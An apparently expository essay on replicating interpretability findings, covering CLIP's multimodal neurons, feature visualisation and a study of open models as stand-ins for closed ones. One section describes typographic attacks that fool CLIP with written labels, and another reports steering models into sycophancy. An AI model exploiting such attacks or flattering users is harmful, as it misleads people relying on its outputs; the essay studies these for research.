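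To study neurons that respond to regions of the world, the researchers showed the network world maps, including unlabeled ones, and recorded which parts activated each neuron. A neuron can respond weakly to part of one map by chance, so they recommend checking that it responds to the same region on several maps and to the names of places there. In RN50x4, they found 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer, for which the five most strongly activating words were all geographic. Because this count can miss neurons that also respond to related words, such as "hockey" for a Canada neuron, they estimate the true share at about 4%, or as high as 8% under a looser definition.

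The researchers also have some evidence about what the neurons do. To see how CLIP represents feelings, they worked out which combinations of image neurons contribute most to captions such as "I feel jealous". For the examples they show, they then gave CLIP a blank image, manually increased the top neuron's activation, and confirmed that the matching emotion word became a better fit for the image. This small steering experiment tests only the top neuron in each combination.

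OpenAI reported that CLIP could often identify staff photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was encoded as a direction across many neurons or in some more complex form.

### What outsiders could check at each stage

Between January and March 2021, outsiders could test the idea of multimodal neurons only on smaller versions of CLIP. A student project from those months used RN50 because the RN50x4 weights weren't public. The students reported strong similarities between the last layers of the two models, including neurons for letters, Trump, Buddha and hats. This was a replication on a substitute model, under fairly favourable conditions, since the same developer made both models and two of Goh's co-authors advised the students. The students looked for similar neurons but didn't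 repeat the tests with labelled images.

Their notes are useful to anyone trying the same thing. To find a Trump neuron, they first made a picture of the word "Trump" and looked for the neuron it activated most, but that neuron responded to writing in general. They then made a picture of "eeeeee" and subtracted its activations, which left neurons related to the meaning of "Trump". Goh and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by subtracting the average activation over pictures of 10,000 English words.

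A neuron's number can also be ambiguous. In this kind of network, each block adds newly computed values to a copy of its input, so "neuron 295" can refer to the input, the new part or the sum. The students found that number 295 was most active on monarch butterflies in the new part but on daisies in the sum. The two differed because about 98% of the sum came from the copied input. A researcher who expected the daisies found in the sum but recorded the new part would find butterflies instead, and might report a failed replication.

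In its March release, OpenAI published the weights of RN50x4, the model that Goh and colleagues had studied, and of another version, RN101. This allowed outsiders to replicate the results directly with any image. OpenAI's *CLIP* repository provides the code to load each model with its image preprocessing. OpenAI warns there that exact numbers may vary slightly between computing devices, so replicators should expect close agreement rather than identical values.

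OpenAI also added every neuron in RN50x4 to Microscope, its website of neuron visualisations. The site started with eight vision models, and The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) dates its launch to April 2020. In *OpenAI Microscope*, the education writer Stephen Downes quotes the site's rationale that when someone makes a claim about neurons, "it's useful if others can quickly explore those neurons". For CLIP, each neuron's page offered optimised images, dataset examples and matching text. The coverage matters more than the individual pages, because readers could open neurons at random and judge whether the ones in the article were typical. They couldn't test a new image on the site, because that requires the weights.

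OpenAI's *clip-featurevis* (2021) is a small code repository for reproducing "some of the diagrams". It may not cover every figure, so readers may want to check before trying to reproduce a particular one. OpenAI last changed the repository on 21 March 2021.

| Date | Material | What it let outsiders check |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Weights of small versions, including RN50 | Whether a smaller relative has similar neurons |
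| March 2021 | Weights of RN50x4 and RN101 | Any neuron in the model studied, on any image |
| March 2021 | Microscope pages for all RN50x4 neurons | Whether the published neurons are typical |
| March 2021 | Code for some figures | How OpenAI made those pictures |
| Later | Weights of larger versions | Whether the findings hold in bigger models |
| Never | The image-text pairs used for training | Where a neuron came from |

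The missing training data affects even simple measurements. Goh and colleagues drew their labelled images from a held-out set with the same distribution as the training data, but outsiders have to use other images. The share of strongly activating images that show Trump depends on how often he appears in the set. The researchers also expressed activations in standard deviations over their own data, so an outsider can't tell exactly which raw value corresponds to 30 standard deviations. A replication on public images could find that 80% or 97% of strongly activating images show Trump without contradicting the original 90%.

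Explanations of why a neuron exists are even harder to check. Goh and colleagues suggest that CLIP develops neurons for people who appear often in the data and provoke strong reactions. They also wonder why CLIP responds to "Merci" and "Danke" even though OpenAI had filtered the training set for English. Perhaps the filter missed some French and German, or perhaps a language with a familiar alphabet is easy to learn from very little data. Only OpenAI could investigate by searching the captions.

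### How feature visualisation works

A feature visualisation is the result of an optimisation, and many of the choices behind it aren't visible in the picture. Split the network into a first part $g$, which turns an image into the activations of some intermediate layer, and a second part $f$, which turns those into the activation of the chosen neuron. The usual recipe looks for

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(g(t(x_\theta)))\big] - \lambda R(x_\theta)$$

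The image $x_\theta$ depends on a list of numbers $\theta$, which start out random. At each step, the program makes the image, applies a random transformation $t$ such as a small shift, rotation or change of size, and runs the network on the result. It then uses derivatives to change $\theta$ so that the neuron becomes more active. The term $R$ penalises unwanted properties of the image, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

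The objective must specify which activation to maximise. A convolutional neuron has one activation at each position in the image. Maximising the average over all positions tends to fill the frame with repeated patterns, and gives a different picture from maximising a single position. The objective must also specify whether the activation is taken before or after the ReLU. After the ReLU, an inactive neuron has a derivative of zero, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow.

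The parametrisation maps $\theta$ to an image. The simplest choice is one number per pixel and colour, but this often produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly and means nothing to a person. Many programs therefore optimise the strengths of wave patterns of different frequencies, which favours larger shapes. The random transformations also help, since noise that depends on exact pixel positions stops activating the neuron when the image shifts. They need to be strong enough to suppress the noise without blurring the details.

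Goh and colleagues needed something extra because their neurons respond to several kinds of image. For such a neuron, the ordinary method may mix a face and a word into nonsense, or show one of them and hide the other. Their solution, faceted feature visualisation, pushes the image towards a chosen theme. They collect images of the theme, such as faces, and train a simple linear classifier on the network's lower layers to tell them from ordinary pictures. With $w$ for the classifier's weights, they then maximise

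$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The product $g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))$ estimates how much each intermediate activation contributes to the neuron, and multiplying by $w$ favours the contributions that are typical of the theme. Goh and colleagues also tried the simpler term $w^{\top}g(x)$, which rewards anything typical of the theme, and got much worse pictures. They think the derivative filters out parts of the theme that have nothing to do with the neuron.

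A face in a face-facet picture isn't evidence that the neuron responds to faces, because the added term pushes the picture toward a face. The kind of face does provide evidence about the neuron. Neurons for different emotions produced smiling, crying and wide-eyed faces under the same facet, and the facet alone can't explain those differences. A replication should run each facet on a few unrelated neurons as a control.

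Some omitted settings, such as the number of steps or the size of the image, would affect only how good the picture looks. Others could change what a reader concludes. With a different random seed, the optimiser can produce a picture of something else the neuron responds to, so one picture per neuron may be incomplete. For faceted pictures, the result also depends on the layer where $g$ ends, the size of $w$, and the images used to train the classifier. Goh and colleagues name public image collections for their face, pose, nature, indoor and architecture facets. Their description gives no source for the text and logo images, an unfortunate omission because the text facet bears directly on the claim that a neuron responds to words.

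Goh and colleagues found it challenging to make feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models, for reasons they say remain unclear. OpenAI hadn't released the larger versions then and said it was still deciding whether and how to do so. Outsiders could look for the cause only after the release. The independent developer zer0int provides code in *CLIP-ViT-Visualization* for visualising features in the transformer-based versions of CLIP, and says it covers every CLIP model. Even with working code, the pictures from the largest models may be less informative than those from RN50x4.

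A more basic problem with treating these pictures as explanations is that an optimised image looks nothing like a photograph, so a network may process the two quite differently. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that visualisations of a neuron showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to what it did on natural images. They also found that unaltered networks process visualisations very differently from natural images. The second finding is more worrying for research like Goh's, because it applies to networks that nobody has altered.

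However, visualisations sometimes contain information the researchers couldn't have put there. The picture for a South African neuron in CLIP included the word "Imbewu", which Goh and colleagues didn't recognise and later learned was the name of a South African television drama. This suggests the optimiser had found something CLIP had learned about South Africa. This is only one example, but it is hard to explain as wishful labelling. The main claims about the Trump neuron are also fairly safe from that objection, because they rest on photographs and labelled images. Anyone with the weights can guard against misleading pictures by checking that natural images resembling a visualisation also activate the neuron.

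### How dataset examples mislead

Dataset examples are real inputs, so they avoid this problem, but the ones that activate a neuron most strongly can still be misleading. The best-known demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of a text model from Google. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a large set of sentences through the model, chose a neuron in the final layer, and read the sentences that activated it most. On one dataset, neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles. On another, with 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Each dataset gave consistent, interpretable patterns for many neurons, so a researcher who used only one would have had no reason to doubt those patterns.

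The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) describes the rest of the experiment. Bolukbasi and colleagues used four datasets and had people look for a pattern in the top ten sentences for each neuron. They proposed three causes of the illusion. A dataset may cover only some of what a neuron responds to, and people may see patterns that aren't there. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A pattern in the top ten may therefore reflect only this similarity.

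One control for this is to look at random directions as well as neurons. Goh and colleagues say that CLIP's neurons seemed more interpretable to them than random directions, though they describe this as a qualitative impression. An outsider with the weights could measure the difference by mixing the top images for neurons and random directions and asking people to label them without knowing which is which.

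Examples from the middle of the range matter as well. For a neuron most responsive to the word "Ghana", Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from images related to ethnicity. Someone who saw only the top images would call this a neuron for East African countries and miss the fact more important to anyone worried about bias in CLIP, which is that the neuron responds to people's appearance in most of the pictures that activate it.

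Sampling equally from each interval of activation reveals such changes but hides how common each level is. Let $p_b$ be the share of all images that fall in interval $b$, and $q_b$ the share of those that show the concept. For a threshold $t$, the two measures used for the Golden Gate Bridge feature become

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\sum_{b\ge t} p_b q_b}{\sum_{b\ge t} p_b}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{\sum_{b\ge t} p_b q_b}{\sum_{b} p_b q_b}.$$

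Labelled images give only $q_b$. Suppose that, out of a million images, 100 fall in the top interval and 95 of those show Trump, while 900,000 fall near zero and 0.1% of those show him. The neuron's sensitivity would be less than 10%, because the images near zero would include 900 pictures of Trump that barely activate it. A chart of $q_b$ would still look excellent, with 95% at the top and 0.1% near zero.

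Those numbers are invented, but Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their plots don't measure how many examples of a category a neuron misses. The test with speeches at a microphone partly makes up for this, because it starts from pictures of a person and measures the activations. Goh and colleagues warn that an image search may not return representative pictures either.

A useful sample would contain random images from every activation interval, including the negative ones, along with the number of images in each. It would also need pictures of the concept, chosen without looking at the activations, and pictures of similar things that shouldn't activate the neuron. The images should come from more than one collection, because "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" showed that the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest different concepts in different datasets.

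Later researchers have addressed parts of this. Anthropic's random samples for Claude 3 Sonnet cover the activation range. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) deals with the problem of narrow datasets by drawing examples from The Pile, which combines many smaller text collections. The strongest examples for each neuron came from at least two of these collections. The researchers concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text, and they leave weaker activations for future work.

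### Typographic attacks

If CLIP responds to a word much as it responds to the thing the word names, then writing the wrong word on an object should make CLIP misclassify it. Testing this requires only the model's outputs. Neuron 1330 in RN50x4, for example, responds to piggy banks and also to the string "\$\$\$". When the researchers put dollar signs on a picture of a dog, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. Handwritten labels on real objects often caused misclassification too.

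To measure how often such typographic attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues pasted a word in the same eight places on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the target class became the most likely one, and they excluded images that CLIP already assigned to that class. Before the attacks, CLIP classified 74.2% of the images correctly.

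| Word added | Target class | How the researchers found the word | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | Looking at neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | Trying class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Looking at neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| \$\$\$ | piggy bank | Looking at neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The third column matters when the attacks are used to test the neurons. "Shark" came from a brute-force search through short class names, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. "Trash", "meow" and the dollar signs came from examining neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text, and they are better evidence because none of them names the target class. The success rates for these three vary a lot, so you can't predict how well an attack will work just from finding a neuron that responds to the text.

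The article credits Alec Radford with first noticing that CLIP was learning to read, and with proposing the attacks after the discovery that it was using text to classify images, so the idea didn't come from the neurons alone. One could predict many of the same mistakes from that observation. The attack might also work just as well if CLIP spread the meaning of "trash" over hundreds of neurons, as it apparently does with San Francisco. Goh and colleagues write that typographic attacks only work on models with multimodal neurons, but the attacks themselves support a weaker claim, that writing and objects affect CLIP's classifications in overlapping ways.

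Someone with access only to the model's outputs could still add controls to the test. A blank label would show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the picture, and scrambled letters would show how much comes from the presence of text, regardless of its meaning. Goh and colleagues found some neurons that respond to related words in several European languages, but no case of CLIP connecting a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. An attack using the Russian word for "trash" in Cyrillic should therefore have little effect. If it worked as well as the English one, that would count against this part of their account.

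With the weights, someone can set neuron 1330 to zero, repeat the attack with the dollar signs, and see how far the success rate falls from 36.4%. A large fall would link the attack to that neuron. If the rate hardly changed, other neurons would be enough for the attack to work, though neuron 1330 might still respond to money as Goh and colleagues report.

### Do other models have the same neurons?

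Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every version of CLIP they looked at, but not always the same ones. Trump was the only person with a neuron in every version. Every version also had an Australia neuron, but some had no neuron for the United Kingdom, which seemed to fall under a Europe neuron instead. The differences didn't simply follow how often a place appeared in the data. If versions from one developer differ this much, a missing UK neuron in someone else's model is very little evidence against the original finding.

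Later research often uses the phrase "multimodal neurons" in a different sense. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) joined GPT-J, an open text model, to an image network that had learned without any text. They trained only a single linear layer to connect the two. They then looked for neurons inside GPT-J that respond to part of an image and make related words more likely in the caption. One of these neurons responds to horses and makes words like "racing" and "ponies" more likely.

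The study's causal evidence is good. Removing up to 6,400 random neurons hardly changed the probability of the caption's main noun, while removing the 6,400 that scored highest for a given noun cut it by 80% on average. That is about 1.4% of the neurons in GPT-J's MLPs, so no single neuron is responsible. These neurons belong to a text model that receives images through an adapter, whereas Goh's belong to an image network and respond to pictures of words. The study suggests that links between images and words can arise in very different systems, but it doesn't replicate the findings about CLIP.

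In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, He and Wang (2024) studied CLIP again with newer methods, extracting features instead of using its neurons directly. They scored each feature by how much it belongs to images or to language, and reported visual, linguistic and shared features. This is consistent with the idea that CLIP connects images and language. But the shared features depend on CLIP's captions as well as its images, so counting them doesn't show how many neurons are like the Spider-Man neuron.

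Models retrained on public data offer the best chance of a more independent test. OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP's training code, and its developers have trained models on LAION, a public collection of links to images with their captions. Their ViT-L/14 model, trained on about two billion pairs, scores 75.3% on ImageNet without training on that task, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's model of the same design. For MetaCLIP, Meta tried to reconstruct how OpenAI chose its data.

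Nearly equal accuracy makes it plausible that the retrained models have similar neurons, but it isn't evidence that they do, since two networks can reach the same score in different ways. ViT-L/14 is also a transformer and has no final convolutional layer like the one in RN50x4. If someone compared its neurons with those Goh studied and found differences, they couldn't tell whether the data or the design was responsible. A cleaner comparison would keep the design fixed and change only the data, then repeat the tests with photographs, drawings and written words on every neuron in the layer. Comparing the share of neurons that respond to all three would be fairer than comparing lists of names.

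Public data would also let researchers test explanations that outsiders can't check for CLIP itself. OpenAI collected CLIP's training data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues guess that data from 2016 would have produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton as well as one for Trump. With a public training set, researchers can count how often each name appears in the captions, predict which people will have neurons, and check whether the trained model has them.

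## How well an open model can stand in for a closed one

Similar scores don't show that two versions of CLIP have the same neurons. The same problem comes up whenever someone tests a claim about Claude or GPT-4 on an open language model, as people have done with Claude's rhyme planning and its reports of concepts injected into its activations. The value of such a test depends on how similar the two models are in the relevant respect. *Surrogate Fidelity*, by Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026), proposes a way to measure part of this similarity using only the log-probabilities that some APIs return. A later revision changed one of the paper's main conclusions.

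### Reading the last layer through an API

When a language model is about to produce a token, its last layer holds a vector $z$. The model also has a fixed vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, and it scores each token by the dot product $z \cdot u_t$. To get probabilities, it exponentiates the scores and divides by their total:

$$P(t) = \frac{\exp(z \cdot u_t)}{\sum_s \exp(z \cdot u_s)}, \qquad \log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C, \qquad C = \log \sum_s \exp(z \cdot u_s)$$

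The constant $C$ depends on the score of every token in the vocabulary, so someone who sees only the top few log-probabilities can't recover it, and can't recover any single score either. But $C$ is the same for every token, so subtracting one log-probability from another removes it:

$$\ell = \log P(\text{True}) - \log P(\text{False}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{True}} - u_{\text{False}}) = z \cdot v$$

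An outsider can use the difference $\ell$, called the log-odds, to measure how far the last layer points in the direction $v$ that separates the two answers. The outsider never sees $z$ or $v$ separately, and $\ell$ is a single number from a vector with thousands of entries, but it is an exact linear readout of a closed model's internal state.

Suppose a model is given a passage and a true-or-false question, and assigns a probability of 0.80 to "True" and 0.20 to "False". The log-odds of "True" are $\log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$. If deleting one sentence from the passage changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the log-odds fall to 0.20. The difference, 1.19, is the sentence's attribution, which measures how much the sentence raised the log-odds of "True". A negative attribution would mean that the sentence lowered them. Repeating this for each sentence in turn gives leave-one-out attributions,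 and takes one query per sentence plus one for the full prompt.

Since log-odds are linear in $z$, attributions are too. If deleting a sentence changes the last layer by $\Delta z$, then

$$\Delta\ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos(\Delta z, v)$$

A sentence can have a large effect on the last layer and still have an attribution of zero if the change it causes is at right angles to $v$. Researchers can measure the size and angle of the change separately in an open-weight model, but in a closed model they can measure only the attribution, which combines the two.

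A model may answer "true", "True" or "TRUE", so Chlenski and colleagues add up the probabilities of nine variants of each label. The sum is no longer exactly one dot product, but they found that it closely follows the single-token version. A worse problem is that the hosted models they tested return log-probabilities for only the top 19 tokens, so every variant of "False" can be missing when a model is nearly certain of "True". They leave those cases out on the true-or-false questions, so the results underrepresent the prompts where a hosted model was most confident.

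### Four kinds of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues compare a stand-in with a target model by measuring a quantity from each over many prompts and computing the squared correlation $r^2$. A value of 1 means one model's numbers predict the other's perfectly after rescaling, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The rescaling matters because GPT-4.1's log-odds go beyond 30, while Llama 3.1 8B's stay under 10.

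| Measure | Taken from the stand-in | Taken from the target | Works on a closed target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | Log-odds | Log-odds | Yes |
| Attribution fidelity | Attributions | Attributions | Yes |
| Mechanistic fidelity | An internal signal, such as attention | The same internal signal | No |
| Cross-level fidelity | An internal signal | Attributions | Yes |

Cross-level fidelity is the closest of these to what a stand-in replication assumes, which is that looking inside the open model reveals something about the closed one. If a linear map turned the stand-in's last layer into the target's and preserved the direction that separates the answers, both prediction and attribution fidelity would be near 1. A low value rules out such a map, which is a reason to use $r^2$ rather than a looser measure, but the models might still resemble each other in a more complicated way.

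The study covers eleven models from four families. The researchers ran four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B on their own hardware. They reached the other six models through APIs and treated them as closed. Three of those are closed (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), but the other three are larger Llama models, so half of the "open-to-closed" pairs have a target whose weights are public. The tasks come from four benchmarks. BoolQ has true-or-false questions about Wikipedia passages, ANLI asks whether one statement follows from another, WinoGrande asks which of two candidates fits a blank in a sentence, and RACE is a multiple-choice reading test. The study tests BoolQ most thoroughly, with 3,270 prompts and 27,516 deletable segments, which include the question and the instructions as well as the passage.

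On BoolQ, the median open-to-closed pair has a prediction fidelity of 0.669 and an attribution fidelity of 0.404. Attribution fidelity is also lower than prediction fidelity on the other three benchmarks. On WinoGrande the figures are 0.198 and 0.128, so an open model that is a decent stand-in for reading comprehension may be a poor one for working out what a blank refers to. Median attribution fidelity on BoolQ also fell to 0.130 when the researchers deleted single words from the prompts instead of sentences.

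Noise in the closed models explains very little of this. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times, and the attributions from two runs of GPT-4o correlated at 0.953. Correcting for this noise raises the median correlation over all 55 pairs only from 0.451 to 0.455. The repeat runs also illustrate the versioning problem that Michaelov and colleagues describe. Gemini returned identical outputs in all five runs, yet its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from the original run about two months earlier, presumably because Google had changed something behind the API.

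Some of the agreement does not depend on the sentences' content. For instance, deleting the question moves almost any model away from its original answer. To estimate this effect, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, from prompts where both models' answers were the same. Over all segments, the shuffled attributions still agreed at 0.175. On passage sentences alone, they agreed at 0.017, while the unshuffled open-to-closed agreement was 0.365. That 0.365 is lower than the headline 0.404 but is better evidence that the models respond to the same content.

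Attention patterns, averaged over heads and layers, agree at 0.904 among the open models, and even the tiny Qwen model attends to much the same places as its larger relatives. But a stand-in's attention predicts a closed model's attributions at only about 0.001. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since attributions can be negative and attention can't. When the researchers ignored the sign and measured only how much each passage sentence mattered, attention explained about 11% of the variation after they controlled for sentence length.

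Deleting a sentence changes the stand-in's last layer, and the size of that change predicts which sentences matter to a closed model better than the stand-in's attention does, at about 40% on the same sentences. It is therefore the better signal to check first. Neither signal shows which way a sentence pushes the answer.

### Holding the answer fixed

The first version of *Surrogate Fidelity* found much higher prediction fidelity than attribution fidelity, and concluded that models which agree on the answer often "disagree on why". The revision adds a check that makes this conclusion much less clear.

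About 62% of BoolQ questions have the answer "True". Two competent models will both give high log-odds on most of those questions and low log-odds on the rest, so a plot of one model's log-odds against the other's shows two clumps far apart. This separation produces a strong correlation even if the models' log-odds are uncorrelated within each clump. Correlations between attributions aren't inflated in the same way, because each attribution is the difference between two log-odds for nearly the same prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B as the stand-in and GPT-4o as the target, prediction fidelity is 0.66 over all questions, 0.42 over those whose answer is "True" and 0.35 over those whose answer is "False".

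The medians over open-to-closed pairs follow the same pattern:

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer is "True" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer is "False" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Both models are right | 0.881 | 0.531 |
| Both right, answer is "True" | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| Both right, answer is "False" | 0.150 | 0.489 |

Holding the correct answer fixed nearly closes the gap. Also keeping only the prompts that both models answer correctly reverses the order, with attribution fidelity higher in all but two or three of the 55 pairs. Keeping only those prompts without separating the two answers widens the gap, because it makes the two clumps more distinct.

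When two models both correctly answer "True", their log-odds can differ only in how confident each model is, and the models hardly agree on that. They agree much more on which parts of the prompt matter. The original slogan is therefore misleading for questions that both models get right, although an $r^2$ around 0.5 still leaves half of the variation unexplained. Pooled prediction fidelity is still a quick way to narrow down a list of candidates, because pairs of models that score high on it nearly always score high on attribution fidelity too (the rank correlation is 0.94).

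The results are less encouraging when the instructions are reworded. The researchers replaced the system prompt on one part of ANLI and compared how each model's log-odds shifted. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed on predictions at 0.84, but their shifts agreed at less than 0.10. Although both models come from the same company, one would be a poor guide to how the other reacts to new instructions.

### When the explanations carry over

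On BoolQ, the open model averages 0.4 mostly because it is a good stand-in on some prompts and useless on others, rather than mediocre on all of them. Its own attributions help to identify the prompts on which it is a good stand-in.

Chlenski and colleagues score each prompt by the attribution of the passage sentence that most strongly supports the stand-in's answer. They call this score the model's support, and computing it requires no access to the target. A high score means that the answer depends heavily on one sentence. Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4o had the same most important passage sentence on 82% of the prompts in the top third by Qwen's support, compared with 47% of the rest. The figures were similar for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Choosing a sentence at random would match GPT-4o 29% of the time, and choosing the one that shares the most words with the question would match 63% of the time, so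 part of the agreement is due to both models relying on the obvious sentence.

A model's confidence in its answer is a poor substitute for a measure of how much that answer depends on particular sentences, since a model can be very sure without relying on any one of them. On the third of prompts where Qwen was most confident, it picked the target's top sentence slightly less often than on the rest.

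The method mostly works for questions whose answer is "True". This is probably because a passage usually states a true answer somewhere, while "False" often depends on information the passage leaves out, which no single deletion can reveal.

Qwen is also a poor stand-in for a hosted model when only the hosted model gets the answer wrong, which may be when auditors most want one. In those cases, the two shared a top sentence on only 40–49% of the high-support prompts, compared with 66–80% when they made the same mistake. An open model can help explain a closed model's errors if it makes the same ones, which is worth checking first.

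### What the test leaves out

These results cover only tasks with a short list of possible answers. Log-odds compare two tokens, and there is no obvious equivalent for a poem or a page of code. Chlenski and colleagues also test only which parts of the input matter, not how the model processes them. Two models could give the word "Dallas" the same attribution when naming the capital of its state, even if only one of them represents Texas as an intermediate step. High attribution fidelity is therefore a reasonable requirement for a stand-in, but it doesn't establish that the two models share a circuit.

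The study includes no Claude or GPT-5 models, because users can't get log-probabilities from them. Someone checking a finding about Claude could instead ask it the same question a hundred times and count the answers. This gives a rough estimate of the probabilities if the API doesn't alter them before sampling. Doing this for the whole BoolQ test would take about three million queries. A test on fifty prompts closely related to the finding would be affordable and probably more informative.

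### Features that recur and features that don't

Studies of open models give mixed evidence about whether different models represent the same things, partly because the studies measure different kinds of similarity.

The most favourable result comes from *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which trained one sparse autoencoder on four models at once, each with about a billion parameters and from a different family (Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma). The four models share a single list of features, but each has its own encoder and decoder. The shared list explained 96.6% as much of the variance in activations as four separate autoencoders did. The researchers could also add a new model later by training only that model's encoder and decoder, and reuse the existing feature labels.

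This shows that one list of features can describe four models well, but not that the models would have produced the same list independently, because the training rewards agreement. Each model's feature activations are trained to reconstruct the activations of the other three. The researchers acknowledge that some of their measures partly reflect this objective, though they never trained the features' meanings to match.

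According to Ognev and colleagues, earlier work found that separately trained autoencoders learn mostly different features even when only the random seed differs. If that's right, it is another reason to treat a failed search for a feature as weak evidence that the feature is absent.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for differences between models as well as similarities. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together, and theirs has some features specific to each model and others that both share. To test the shared features, they took a direction that makes Llama 3.1 8B sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder. They identified the shared features closest to that direction in Llama, averaged the corresponding directions in Qwen3 8B, and steered Qwen with the result. Qwen became sycophantic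 in a very similar way. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the translated direction changed Qwen's behavior.

Some features seem to belong to only one model. Qwen has one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, which controls whether it censors sensitive topics, and Llama has one for American exceptionalism. In another comparison, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. (Reserving 5% of the features for differences between the models was a design choice, not an estimate of how much models differ.) These differences involve political stance and refusal, where developers' choices of data and training plausibly have a large effect. An open model is probably a safer stand-in for how Claude recalls state capitals than for how it decides what to refuse.

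Usama and Chang (2026) are more sceptical. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, they conclude that models encode problems in similar ways but work out answers differently. They compared models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems, using a measure that is high when two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The models' similarity averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

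But the similarity measure may be flawed. Networks with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, while trained models scored 0.612. Usama and Chang take this to mean that much of the similarity comes from architecture. It also makes a high score weak evidence of shared knowledge. In another test, they removed the information that predicts whether a model will be right, and only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed. They take this to mean that models share the information without using it. But a model may not need this information to answer, so I don't think we should infer much about other kinds of shared information.

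The drop in later layers seems to conflict with Chlenski's results, where agreement on attributions is below 0.08 for the first half of the network and rises to about 0.40 at the end. The two can both be true, because Usama and Chang compare whole activation vectors, while Chlenski and colleagues look only along the direction that separates the two answers. Models may converge on the answer in that one direction while the rest of their activations become less alike. (About a quarter of the late agreement also appears along random directions, so it isn't all about the answer.)

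### Saying what is supposed to generalise

Disagreements like this are easier to sort out if researchers say what they expect two models to have in common. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests five ways in which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another. Applied to the Dallas example, they look like this:

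| Correspondence | What a claim about other models might be |
|---|---|
| Functional | They have features that represent Texas and affect which capital they name |
| Relational | The "Texas" features receive input from "Dallas" and pass it on to "Austin" |
| Positional | The "Texas" features are about halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | The features appear after a similar amount of training |
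| Configurational | The features have a similar geometric arrangement |

Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum for saying that two models have the same mechanism, and other kinds of correspondence as further evidence. Functional and relational claims are the most useful for closed models, because a developer can describe them without releasing weights and other researchers can test them on any open model. Testing a developmental claim requires checkpoints saved during training, which companies rarely publish.

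Trott compared attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token across Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size. In every size, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their location varied much more. In the smallest model, the head was in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Since models with the same design and training data can develop the same kind of head in different layers, finding a feature at a different depth in Llama than in Claude should count only weakly against a replication.

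These heads are among the simplest mechanisms, and Trott measured only where they attend, not what the model uses them for. He deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that if generalisation fails there, it is unlikely to work anywhere. Success in the easy case does not show how well a mechanism such as two-step reasoning generalises.

### A procedure for choosing a stand-in

The following steps combine these results. Their order matters because researchers may be tempted to start with the model that has the best tools and assume it is similar enough to the closed one.

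1. Write down the claim and the kind of correspondence it needs. "Claude represents the intermediate state" is a functional claim, and a suitable stand-in has to perform the same task, but it doesn't need the same number of layers.

2. Pick a size at which the model reliably does the task. Qwen 2.5 0.5B was a poor match for every other model in Chlenski's study, including larger Qwens, because it barely separated true answers from false ones. Beyond that point size mattered less: Llama 3.1 8B picked GPT-4o's top sentence on 79% of its high-support prompts, close to the 82% for the larger Qwen. It helps to test two or three sizes from one family, since a mechanism that gets clearer as models grow is more likely to exist in a larger closed model.

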